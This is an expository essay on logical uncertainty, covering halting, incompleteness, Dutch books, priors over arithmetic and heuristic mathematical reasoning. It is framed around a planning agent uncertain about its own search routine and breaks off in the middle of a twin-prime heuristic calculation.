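# How reasoning agents should act under logical uncertainty about their own computations

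## What is logical uncertainty, and why does an agent have it about its own programs?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things a reasoner already knows. Someone can read a program, know its input, and still not know what it will print, because nobody has yet done the work of tracing it through. Any agent with a finite computer and a deadline faces this uncertainty. *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines it more briefly as "uncertainty about computations". The statistician I. J. Good wrote about the problem in 1950, and logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have returned to it since.

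Suppose an agent needs a plan and has started a search routine, a part of its own code that checks an endless list of candidate plans one by one until it finds one that meets every requirement. The agent knows the routine's source code and exact input, but it does not know whether the routine will return a plan in a moment, in a very long time, or never. It has to choose between waiting and using a rule of thumb that immediately gives a mediocre plan.

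### Observation and thought

An agent may be unsure what a program will output because it doesn't know the input or because it hasn't done the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Suppose an onlooker knows which algorithm the computer runs. The onlooker may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see. Or they may know the input but still be unsure of the output, because the algorithm determines whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even and they have never calculated that digit.

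Uncertainty about the coin is empirical because someone has to look at it to learn how it landed. The digit's parity follows from the definition of pi, so uncertainty about it is logical, and a person with enough time and paper could resolve it by calculation alone.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*, illustrate the same distinction with a box that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. A reasoner with empirical uncertainty does not know which machine is inside the box. A reasoner with logical uncertainty may have the machine's blueprint and understand every lever, but still be unable to tell which chute the ball will come out of. An exchange about their paper gives a poker example. A player who cannot see the opponent's cards has empirical uncertainty, while a player who knows the cards and the rules but has not worked out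 which hands those cards can make has logical uncertainty.

Most practical situations, including the planning agent's, involve both empirical and logical uncertainty. A power cut might stop the machine, and the agent can learn that only by observation. But whether the routine, running as written, ever finds a plan depends only on the code and the input, and the agent has both. Waiting for the routine is therefore a way of thinking, since each step is part of a calculation with only one possible result, though the wait may feel like watching an experiment.

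Because of that last feature, someone who is logically uncertain may take seriously an outcome that cannot happen. Before anyone looks at the coin, heads and tails are both consistent with everything the onlooker knows. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a different case, a short program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, using fewer than a googol (10 to the power 100) symbols. A reader could imagine it ending with "proof found" or with "no proof found", but one of those endings was always logically impossible, and nobody knew which.

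### Why no general test for halting exists

A program is a finite list of instructions. It *halts* on a given input if it eventually stops, and otherwise it runs for ever. A program can run for ever without repeating itself. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, describe a program that searches for larger and larger twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13, which differ by two) and prints a digit each time it finds a new pair. If only finitely many such pairs exist, the program will at some point print its last digit and then keep searching for ever. Someone watching it could not tell this from a search that was about to find the next pair, and the planning agent has the same problem when it watches its routine.

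No program can take any program and any input and always report correctly whether the program halts on that input. In the standard argument, as Hamkins and Nenu give it, we assume that such a tester exists and use it to build a new program, q. Given the text of some program p, q uses the tester to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. If the tester reports that p halts, q goes into an endless loop, and if it reports that p does not halt, q halts at once. When q is given its own text, it therefore halts if the tester reports that it does not, and runs forever if the tester reports that it halts, so the tester is wrong in both cases.

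Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu find that Turing's machines had no provision for stopping, and that the self-referential argument appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook. Turing proved that a closely related problem, whether a program will ever print a given symbol, is undecidable. A method for solving either problem could be used to solve the other, and Hamkins and Nenu think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit.

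Each program either halts on a particular input or does not, and despite the theorem, people can often show which. Software engineers have tools that automatically prove termination for much of the code people write. Running a program for long enough will also show that it halts, if it does, but no amount of running is guaranteed to show that it never will.

A real computer has finite memory, so it must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, one could find out whether a program halts by running it until one of these happens. But a memory of a million bits has 2 to the power 1,000,000 possible states, and a repetition could take longer than anyone can wait. The agent could guarantee that its routine stops by setting a time limit, but it still wouldn't know in advance whether the routine will find a plan before the limit. Real agents are therefore usually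 uncertain about their own programs because the answer would take too much computation to find, and less often because the question is strictly undecidable.

### Running a copy does not help

The agent has the routine's source code, but fully simulating the routine on the same hardware would reveal the search's outcome no sooner than running the original. The simulation has to carry out every step of the search and do some extra bookkeeping.

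*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) adapts the halting argument to show that any general method for predicting programs' answers must, for some programs, take longer than those programs take to answer. Suppose we number all programs that answer yes-or-no questions, stop each one after a fixed time limit, and count a failure to answer as "no". If a general method could predict, within the same limit, any of these programs' answers to any question, someone could use it to write a contrary program. Given a number k, the contrary program would predict what program k answers when given k, then give the opposite answer. If the method fits within the time limit, the contrary program roughly does too, so it has its own number in the list. Given that number, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

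The same holds for an agent trying to foresee its own decisions. Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) makes the same point about any device with a finite budget and some overhead in simulation, including circuits of fixed depth. When two agents try to predict each other by simulation, each runs the other's computation, which includes a simulation of its own. Demski and Garrabrant observe in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that this leads to an infinite loop.

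These arguments concern general methods and still allow for many shortcuts in particular cases. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, note that astronomers predict planetary orbits from Kepler's laws without tracking individual gas molecules, and that a simulator could skip the inefficiencies in some programs. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has suggested that many other processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that only a near-complete simulation will reveal what they do, but Krumm and Müller were unable to prove their own related conjecture. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, argues that an agent with only slightly more computing power than another can predict it. The planning agent does have more power than its own subroutine, but it has no reason to think that this search has a shortcut.

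Lloyd recounts that for years he would study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feel that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order because she had noticed the pattern, without having to simulate his brain. An agent can hope to forecast its own routine in the same way, with little computation and often correctly, but never with certainty.

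### What proof can and cannot settle

Before relying on forecasts, the agent might try to prove something about the routine by reasoning about its code. Proofs are written in a formal system, which consists of axioms (statements accepted without proof) and fixed rules of inference. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas that a machine can check step by step, and a theorem is a statement that has a proof. The system is *consistent* if no statement and its negation are both theorems.

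The standard system for reasoning about whole numbers is Peano arithmetic. Its axioms describe zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction, which says that if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Because numbers can encode programs and their runs, a sentence of arithmetic can express a claim such as "this routine halts on this input."

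If the routine halts, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, because a record of the run serves as a proof. But suppose Peano arithmetic also proved every true claim that a program never halts, and no false ones. A machine could then decide whether any program halts by alternately running it for another step and listing another theorem, until either the program halted or a proof that it never halts appeared. This machine would be the general halting tester that cannot exist. So, if Peano arithmetic proves only truths, some programs run forever even though the axioms neither prove nor refute that they do.

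A sentence is *independent* of a formal system when the system can neither prove nor refute it. Kurt Gödel showed in his first incompleteness theorem that such sentences exist for every consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can recognise. By his second theorem, no such system can prove its own consistency.

The second theorem gives a concrete example of a routine whose behavior the agent could not determine, and its code would fit on a page. The routine goes through all the proofs in Peano arithmetic, shortest first, and halts if one of them ends in "0 = 1". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the routine never halts, but an agent that reasons only within Peano arithmetic cannot prove this.

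The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that none of this makes a truth unprovable in any absolute sense. Independence is always relative to a system, and anyone can add an independent sentence as a new axiom. Standard set theory, a much stronger system, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but it has independent sentences of its own, as does every further extension whose axioms a machine can recognise.

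An agent without a proof may therefore be in one of two positions. A finite calculation might settle the question, as it would for a remote digit of pi, but the agent doesn't yet have the resources to run it. Or the sentence might be independent of the agent's current axioms, in which case no calculation from them will ever settle it. The agent usually cannot tell which position it is in, and its deadline is the same in both.

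### Credences

What the agent needs in the meantime is a way of being more or less confident. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. One can think of it as a price: an agent with credence 0.7 in a claim regards 70 cents as fair for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. Writing P(A) for the credence in A, the basic laws of probability are these:

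- P(A) = 1 if A is a theorem, and P(A) = 0 if A contradicts the axioms.
- If A implies B, then P(A) is at most P(B).
- If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). In particular, P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1.
- The credence in B given A, written P(B | A), is P(A and B) divided by P(A), provided P(A) is above 0.

Credences that obey these laws are *coherent*. A limited reasoner can easily meet some of the laws' requirements. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a program whose output on the input 7 nobody has computed. An agent can see that the claims "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" exclude each other, and can keep its credences in them from adding up to more than 1 long before it knows the output. But the laws also require certainty about every theorem, which amounts to logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner already knows all the consequences of what it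 knows. The planning agent does not know all these consequences, which is why it needs to run the search.

### What the agent still has to decide

The agent must first decide what credence to give a claim such as "the routine will return a plan" when it has neither a proof nor a refutation. Mathematicians often hold opinions about unproved conjectures, so the task is evidently not hopeless. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems addressed to mathematicians, raises the question for agents that act only on what they can prove within a fixed budget. Such an agent divides claims into those it has proved in time and all others, which range from near-certainties to wild guesses.

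The agent must also judge now how far to rely on the credences it would have if it waited and computed further. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent making long-term plans has to trust the reasoning of a future self that has learned things it does not yet know. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem suggests why this is difficult, since an agent that reasons within a consistent formal system cannot prove even that the system will never lead it into contradiction.

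Finally, the agent has to choose what to do in the meantime. It can let the search run, give the processor to some other calculation, or stop and use the rule of thumb, and each option has drawbacks. Good credences alone are not enough to make this choice. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own algorithm, which assigns a credence to every sentence of arithmetic but does not "think about what to think about".

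## Why does ordinary probability theory not allow doubt about theorems, and can it be repaired?

Under the laws of probability, an agent cannot doubt anything it could in principle prove. If A implies B, then P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), so P(B) is at least P(A). Garrabrant and colleagues apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent agent must then be at least as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, so the agent's credence in the claim must be 0.

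Such an agent also cannot learn anything from a proof. Its credence in B given a theorem T is P(B and T) divided by P(T), which equals P(B) because P(T) is already 1. If the planning agent's search routine will eventually return a plan, a coherent agent is certain of this before the search begins. It can doubt only independent arithmetical sentences, which calculation cannot settle, but the planning agent needs to be uncertain about results it has not yet computed.

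In many applications nobody notices the problem. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives the example of choosing between two hypotheses about a coin's bias, where anyone who understands the set-up can immediately see all the logical relations. The problem is easier to see when a first-year student who has just learned to draw up truth tables has to check Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. This formula is a logical truth, so a coherent student would be certain of it from the start. Yet it would be strange to call a student irrational for being unsure at first and growing more confident as each of the four rows comes out true.

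### The Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the best-known argument for obeying the laws anyway. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent's credences commit it to accepting individually, but that together lose it money however things turn out. The argument treats an agent's credence in a claim as the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, so the agent should buy the ticket at any lower price.

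Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that some digit is even and credence 0.6 that it is odd. The agent will pay 59 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is even, and another 59 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is odd. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent spends $1.18 to receive $1.

An agent that ignores an implication can lose money in the same way. Suppose A implies B, but the agent has credence 0.7 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.5 in not-B. A bookie sells it a ticket on A for 69 cents and a ticket on not-B for 49 cents. The two tickets cannot both pay, so the agent has again spent $1.18 and will get back at most $1. De Finetti proved that bookies can guarantee that an agent loses money if and only if its credences break the laws of probability.

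The philosopher James Joyce reached the same conclusion in 1998 without mentioning money. Suppose we score each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. Credences of 0.6 in "even" and 0.6 in "odd" score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever the digit is. Credences of 0.5 in each would score 0.50, so the agent would have been more accurate with them in either case.

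In these examples the agent could find its mistake by comparing its own credences, without knowing anything about the digit. But the argument also counts against agents whose only fault is that they have not finished a calculation. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and an agent that has not calculated it has credence 0.9 that it is not. A bookie who has done the calculation sells the agent a ticket on "not a 7" for 89 cents. The ticket pays in no logically possible world, so this one sale counts as a Dutch book. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the objection that the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the agent does not. To be safe from every such bookie, the agent would have to be logically omniscient.

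The agent loses its 89 cents the way someone might lose a bet on a horse race to a person who already knows the result. The loss is a reason to be careful about whom one bets with, but it hardly shows that the agent's credences were unreasonable given what it had worked out. Ian Hacking, and later Eells, therefore asked for a weaker test that a limited agent could pass. Logical induction later supplied one by considering only betting strategies that a program can carry out efficiently.

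### Which possibilities count

I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that an agent needs logical omniscience to satisfy both coherence and Bayes' theorem, and he proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. Later philosophers have worked most on Hacking's 1967 version, in which an agent has to keep P(A) at or below P(B) only once it has recognised that A implies B.

Hacking's justification starts from the words "however things turn out". A Dutch book loses money in every possible world, so the argument depends on which worlds count as possible. Pettigrew points out that if only the actual world counted, every losing bet would be irrational, which nobody believes. We excuse the loser because they could not tell which world was actual. By the same reasoning, we should excuse an agent that has not yet ruled out a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are only finitely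 many primes. The worlds that matter are those Hacking called *personally possible*, meaning those the agent has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other kind of thought.

Pettigrew considers an agent that has credences in only three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact the sentence "A or B". The agent's credences are unrestricted at first, and each discovery adds a restriction.

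| What the agent has noticed | Worlds it has not ruled out | What its credences must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | All 8 combinations of true and false | Nothing beyond lying between 0 and 1 |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | P(C) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| A and B cannot both be true | 3 | P(C) = P(A) + P(B) |

The agent thus becomes subject to the ordinary laws one at a time, as it discovers the facts that make them apply. According to Pettigrew, if the agent learns a sentence in which it already had a credence, it should condition on that sentence in the usual way. If it learns something for which it had no sentence, such as how A and B are related, it should treat its old credences as a weighted average over the worlds it had not ruled out, drop the worlds it now rules out, and rescale the remaining weights to add up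 to 1.

For example, let P(A) = 1/4, P(B) = 2/3 and P(A or B) = 3/4. These credences give weights of 2/12 to "both true", 1/12 to "only A", 6/12 to "only B" and 3/12 to "neither". If a truth table then shows that A and B cannot both be true, the first weight becomes 0 and the others grow to 1/10, 6/10 and 3/10. The new credences are 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in "A or B". An agent that plans to revise its credences in any other way is open to a Dutch book made of bets placed before and after it learns this, even when only personally possible worlds count.

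Critics reply that this still requires a form of omniscience, because the agent must be certain of every sentence that is true in all its personally possible worlds, and it might not notice that a sentence is true in all of them. Pettigrew answers that a sentence is true in all these worlds only when the agent's own thinking has ruled out every world in which it is false, and that this cannot happen without the agent realising it.

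That seems right for one short deduction, but less clearly right for many deductions combined. Someone who reads a sudoku puzzle and knows the rules has, in one sense, excluded every grid but the solution, but still has an hour's work to find it. Pettigrew could say that the solver has not ruled out the other grids until the work is done, but that reply depends on what counts as ruling out a world, which Pettigrew leaves open.

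The theory might also seem to allow laziness, since an agent that never reasons never rules anything out. Pettigrew responds that an agent should reason further whenever the expected benefit to its later choices outweighs the time and effort of reasoning. Only an agent that could reason without time or effort would then have to be logically omniscient.

### Learning that a theory explains what is already known

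Daniel Garber used Hacking's idea in 1983 to solve a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein showed that general relativity yields the observed shift, physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But if someone is already certain of the observation E, then P(E) = 1, and conditioning on E leaves their credence in the theory H unchanged.

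Garber's answer is that Einstein learned something else, namely that H entails E. An omniscient agent would have known this all along, but a limited one can treat "H entails E" as a separate sentence and be unsure of it. Suppose an agent is certain of E and divides the rest of its credence like this:

- 0.2 that H is true and entails E
- 0.1 that H is true and does not entail E
- 0.2 that H is false and entails E
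- 0.5 that H is false and does not entail E

Its credence in H is 0.3. When it learns that H entails E, only the first and third cases remain, and its credence in H rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

This explains how a derivation can count as evidence. But if the four numbers had been 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the same discovery would have lowered the agent's credence in H from 0.3 to 0.25, and nothing in the set-up makes one starting point better than the other. Garber's agent also remains omniscient about a large part of logic, because it must be certain of every formula that is true in all rows of its truth table, and a table for 300 basic sentences has 2^300 rows.

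In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, Haim Gaifman restricted the agent further. At any one time it works with a limited stock of sentences and deductions, and its credences have to be coherent only within that stock. A real machine could meet this demand, but it could still hold almost any opinion about the outcome of a long calculation. Pettigrew also prefers not to assume that all of an agent's reasoning at a given time happens in one small language.

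### The credence before the proof

All these repairs permit doubt about theorems, but they barely constrain how much doubt an agent should have. Garrabrant and colleagues criticize the whole approach for this. An agent that only has to respect implications it has proved still needs a way to choose its credences when it merely suspects an implication.

The gap is plain even for a digit of pi. Leonard Savage observed in 1967 that someone who has to bet on a remote digit must, to obey the laws of probability, calculate it first, even if the calculation costs more than the bet could win. He wanted a theory that took this cost into account. It also seems obvious that someone who skips the calculation should give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. Yet Hacking's rule also allows them to be 99% sure that the digit is a 9, as long as the ten credences add up to 1, because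 this violates no implication they know of.

For most conjectures, it isn't even obvious what the right probability would be. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, recalls Kurt Gödel's example of the claim that for every n there is at least one digit other than 0 between the nth and the n²th decimal digits of pi. Gödel thought that the probability of this claim approaches 1 as people check it for larger n. The logician George Boolos wondered how to calculate this probability, and how far one would have to check before it exceeded 0.999.

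MacFie suggests that we should not simply adopt the laws of probability, since Bayesians derived them for uncertainty about the physical world. We could instead imitate their method, starting from what a limited reasoner can compute and asking which rules then lead to good bets. But we can't test a rule on a single question, because the best credence in any decidable claim is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and some trivial program happens to print that number. So we have to judge a method by how well it does on a whole class of questions.

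The choice of class and of scoring matters a lot. If we score methods by their worst result, answering 1/2 to everything is the best policy unless the problem can be solved exactly. If we score them by their average result, we have to decide how often each kind of question comes up. MacFie concludes that some subjectivity will probably remain, as it does in choosing a prior for ordinary evidence.

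### Priors over every sentence of arithmetic

Logicians have also tried to fix all the credences in advance. A *prior* is the assignment of credences an agent has before it receives any evidence. Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent prior over sentences amounts to a total weight of 1 spread over the complete theories that contain the agent's axioms. A complete theory is consistent and settles every sentence as true or false. The credence in a sentence is the combined weight of the theories that contain it.

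Every one of these theories contains all the theorems, so the prior gives each theorem probability 1. An agent that is still calculating cannot adopt this prior but can use it as a target. The agent runs a program that outputs provisional credences, which may be wrong about many theorems but approach the prior as the program runs longer. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the target as the beliefs the agent would have after thinking for an infinite time.

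Abram Demski proposed one such prior in 2012. His method builds a theory by drawing sentences at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones, and discarding any sentence that contradicts those already kept. The credence in a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. Demski also asked that a prior give some credence to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even a theory with infinitely many axioms, such as Peano arithmetic.

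Marcus Hutter and colleagues started from a longer wish list in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). They proved that priors meeting every wish exist, and worked out when an agent can extend its beliefs about finitely many sentences to all the others. One of their wishes was that an agent should be able to become certain of a general law by checking its instances. This property, now known as the *Gaifman condition*, says that for any property F:

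P(every number has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0, 1, 2, …, n all have F)

An agent that satisfies this condition has no doubt about a general claim beyond its doubts about the particular cases. This seems natural, since "every number has F" appears to mean only that 0 has F, 1 has F, and so on. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that an agent automatically satisfies the condition if it considers only worlds whose objects are exactly the ordinary numbers.

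### What the Gaifman condition costs

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of inductive reasoning whose language could state scientific hypotheses and whose probabilities were accessible, ideally computable by a machine. Mercier and colleagues, who took their question from Putnam, show that these two requirements conflict once the language includes arithmetic, and that the Gaifman condition makes the conflict much worse.

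The planning agent's routine illustrates the difficulty. "The routine never halts" means that for every n, the routine has not halted by step n. If it in fact never halts, each of these particular claims is a theorem, since anyone can check it by running the routine for n steps. A coherent prior therefore gives credence 1 to any finite number of them together and, by the Gaifman condition, to "the routine never halts". If the routine does halt, a coherent prior gives that claim credence 0. The same argument applies to every program, so the prior gives credence 1 to the correct answer about whether each one halts. A machine that could calculate these credences even roughly could then decide whether any given program halts, which no machine can do.

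The same step works for more complicated claims, such as "this program halts on every input". The prior already gives the correct credence, 0 or 1, to the claim that the program halts on each particular input, so by the Gaifman condition it also gives the correct credence to the claim about all inputs. Repeating the argument for each further "for every" or "there is" shows that a coherent prior satisfying the Gaifman condition gives credence 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

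Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, Gödel's technique for letting sentences refer to their own code numbers would produce a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true". L would then be true if and only if it was not true.

No program can compute our prior, or even approach it in the limit by revising its answers forever. Suppose one could. Arithmetic can express facts about programs, including whether this program's output for a given sentence converges to 1. The formula expressing this would pick out exactly the true sentences, which contradicts Tarski's theorem.

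Gaifman and Marc Snir knew of this obstacle in 1982 and tried to get around it. They called a prior definable if arithmetic could define the credences it assigns to simple empirical sentences, since those credences determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these simple sentences contain no arithmetic apart from names for numbers. The workaround therefore does not help an agent that is uncertain about arithmetic itself.

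### What remains without it

An agent can drop the Gaifman condition and still be coherent, because the axioms of Peano arithmetic also hold in structures that contain extra objects larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agent's prior can put some weight on a structure in which the routine "halts" at one of these extra steps. The agent is then certain that the routine has not halted by any particular ordinary step, but still has some doubt about whether it ever halts.

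Mercier and colleagues describe a coherent prior of this kind that a program can approach in the limit. The program starts with Peano arithmetic as its theory and goes through a list of all sentences. It adds each sentence that is consistent with the theory so far, and otherwise adds the sentence's negation. The program cannot confirm that a sentence is consistent with the theory, but it can treat the sentence as consistent until a contradiction turns up, then correct that choice and all later ones. Each choice eventually stops changing. The resulting prior assigns only credences of 0 and 1, but averaging several versions with different starting assumptions gives credences in between.

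Mercier and colleagues also prove that no program can do better than approach such a prior. Suppose a program could calculate a coherent prior to any desired accuracy. We could then go through the sentences in order, choosing either each sentence or its negation so that the credence in the conjunction of all our choices stayed above 0. At least one of the two always works, and calculating enough decimal places would eventually reveal one. This would give us a program that lists a complete and consistent theory containing Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

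Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that relaxing coherence does not save the Gaifman condition either, if we also want the prior to be *non-dogmatic*, meaning that it avoids extreme credences in claims that nobody has proved or refuted. Suppose the earlier claim "program p halts on every input" is false. Then p runs for ever on some input. The Gaifman condition requires the prior to assign credence 1 to p running for ever on that input, and even a very weak form of coherence then forces the prior's credence in the original claim to 0.

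If every true claim of this form had a credence above 0, positive credence would therefore pick out exactly the programs that halt on every input. For a prior that a program approaches in the limit, a credence is positive exactly when the program's outputs all stay above some fixed positive number from some stage onwards. Logicians know that no condition of that form picks out exactly the programs that halt on every input, so the prior must give credence 0 to some true claims.

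The table lists the combinations. "Approachable" means that some program's provisional credences converge to the prior.

| Wishes | Can one prior satisfy them all? |
|---|---|
| Coherent, and calculable to any accuracy | No, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem |
| Coherent and approachable | Yes |
| Coherent, and satisfies the Gaifman condition | Yes, but it has to match the truth about every sentence |
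| Coherent and approachable, and satisfies the Gaifman condition | No, by Tarski's theorem |
| Weakly coherent, approachable and non-dogmatic, and satisfies the Gaifman condition | No, by Sawin and Demski's result |

Garrabrant and colleagues gave up the Gaifman condition when they designed logical induction, and this looks like the right choice for the planning agent. Without the condition, the agent may never become fully certain that an endless search is endless, however long it watches. But some doubt is reasonable if the agent's axioms cannot prove that the search never ends.

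Mercier and colleagues are much less satisfied with a prior that is merely approachable, which they consider as useless in practice as one that arithmetic cannot define at all. Statisticians also rely on methods that are guaranteed to work only in the long run, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks as the data grow. With an approachable prior, nobody can say at any given stage how far the program's current answer is from its final one, or even whether it is too high or too low.

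That verdict is fair if the agent gets only the limit. But an agent with a deadline will act on its provisional credences, and those can be much more sensible in one program than in another that approaches the same prior. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner that is 100% sure of two incompatible claims until it can calculate the answer, yet is coherent in the limit.

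## How do mathematicians judge claims they cannot prove, and how often are they right?

Bernhard Riemann wrote in 1859 that it was "very probable" that all the zeros of a certain function lie on one line. He had looked for a proof without success and continued his paper without one. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, discusses this remark alongside the proof that the mathematician Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's AI models 167 years later. Mathematicians have long judged claims they cannot yet prove, as the planning agent must, though they rarely assign probabilities and have no agreed theory of how to form these judgments. Enough of their conjectures have now been proved or refuted to check how well they judged.

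### Evidence short of proof

The zeros in Riemann's hypothesis determine how evenly the primes spread out. By 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had checked by computer that the first twelve trillion or so lie on the line. A week before Alpöge's proof, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics network Mathstodon, described a much smaller check, up to height 100 million. It used Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, and took over 240,000 hours of processor time. The user remarked that the outcome was never in doubt.

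It is unclear how much such checks should count. MacFie quotes the logician Gottlob Frege, who thought arithmetic was poorly suited to induction because it has "none of that uniformity" found in other fields. Unlike ravens, which resemble each other, each number has properties of its own, and a large number can have properties that no small one has.

In some other areas of mathematics, a few examples can be strong evidence for a general claim. The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving two neighbours the same colour. If some map needed five, almost every sufficiently large map would need five too, because large random maps nearly always contain a copy of any given small one. Colouring a few large random maps with four colours would therefore have given strong evidence for the theorem before anyone proved it.

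George Pólya collected the patterns behind such judgments in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). In the most basic one, a conjecture A implies a consequence B, B turns out to be true, and A becomes more credible. If the credences respect the implication, confirming B raises the credence in A from P(A) to P(A)/P(B). An initial credence of 0.3 in A rises only to 0.33 if B started at 0.9, but to 0.75 if B started at 0.4. A surprising consequence therefore supports A much more than an expected one, which is why the thousandth routine check adds so little support.

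In the discussion of *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016), the philosopher David Corfield considers someone who has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that if the height is 0, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula must do this, but a wrong one might do it by luck, and Corfield assigns a credence of 0.1 to the formula being wrong and still passing this check. The credence in the formula then rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. The person already knew the area of a ring and has learned only that the formula agrees with it, as in Garber's account of Einstein and Mercury.

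Analogy is harder to put into numbers. Leonhard Euler wanted the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … and treated sin x / x as if it were a polynomial, which one can factorise by its roots:

sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Multiplying this out gives an x² term of −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π². The coefficient of x² in the known series for sin x / x is −1/6, so the sum should be π²/6, or about 1.644934. Factoring the function using only its roots was unsafe, since eˣ sin x / x has the same roots but a different series. But the answer matched Euler's numerical estimate to several decimal places, and the same method reproduced a series for π/4 that Leibniz had already found. Karl Weierstrass's theory of factorisation justified the step in the following century. Pólya thought that an analogy supports a conjecture to the extent that one can hope to find a common ground, such as this theory,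 from which both the conjecture and the known fact it resembles would follow.

Mathematicians sometimes come to believe a conjecture because they find evidence for a broader one that implies it. According to the topologist John Morgan, whom Corfield quotes, experts had no consensus about the Poincaré conjecture, which says that a sphere is the only closed three-dimensional space in which every loop shrinks to a point. William Thurston then proposed a general classification of such spaces, which implies the Poincaré conjecture, and found evidence for it in quite different cases. Experts came to believe both. Morgan called this paradoxical, but a coherent agent that is 90% sure of the classification must be at least 90% sure of the Poincaré conjecture.

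Failed attempts to refute a conjecture are also evidence for it, especially when a sceptic makes them. In 1950, Alan Turing used an early computer in Manchester to search for a zero off the critical line, which would have disproved the Riemann hypothesis. He hoped to find one but didn't. Under Pólya's patterns, this failure should raise confidence in the hypothesis, but the patterns don't determine by how much. Pólya thought the strength of such an inference would always vary from person to person.

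### Counting twin primes with a random model

A *heuristic argument* yields a number and is used to estimate whether a mathematical claim is true without proving it, usually by treating part of a structure as random. The standard example concerns twin primes.

By the prime number theorem, the share of primes among whole numbers near a large n is about 1/log n, where log is the natural logarithm. Yuan suggests this as a reasonable credence that a particular large number is prime, before anyone has checked it for divisors. In the 1930s, Harald Cramér studied a model that treats each n as prime with probability 1/log n, independently of the others. In this model, the chance that n and n + 2 are both prime is about 1/(log n)², and adding these chances for n up to 100 million gives an expected total of about 333,530 pairs.

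This estimate is flawed because it ignores divisibility. The same calculation predicts nearly as many pairs n and n + 1 that are both prime, but one of two consecutive numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. We can correct the estimate one prime at a time by comparing how often that prime divides neither n nor n + 2 with how often it divides neither of two unrelated numbers.

- For 2, two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/4. But n + 2 is odd whenever n is, so the true figure is 1/2, and we multiply the estimate by 2.
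- For 3, two unrelated numbers both escape with probability 4/9. For n and n + 2 to escape, n must leave remainder 2, which has probability 1/3. We multiply by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4.
- For any larger prime p, the true figure is 1 − 2/p instead of (1 − 1/p)², so we multiply by p(p − 2)/(p − 1)². This is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and it soon gets very close to 1.

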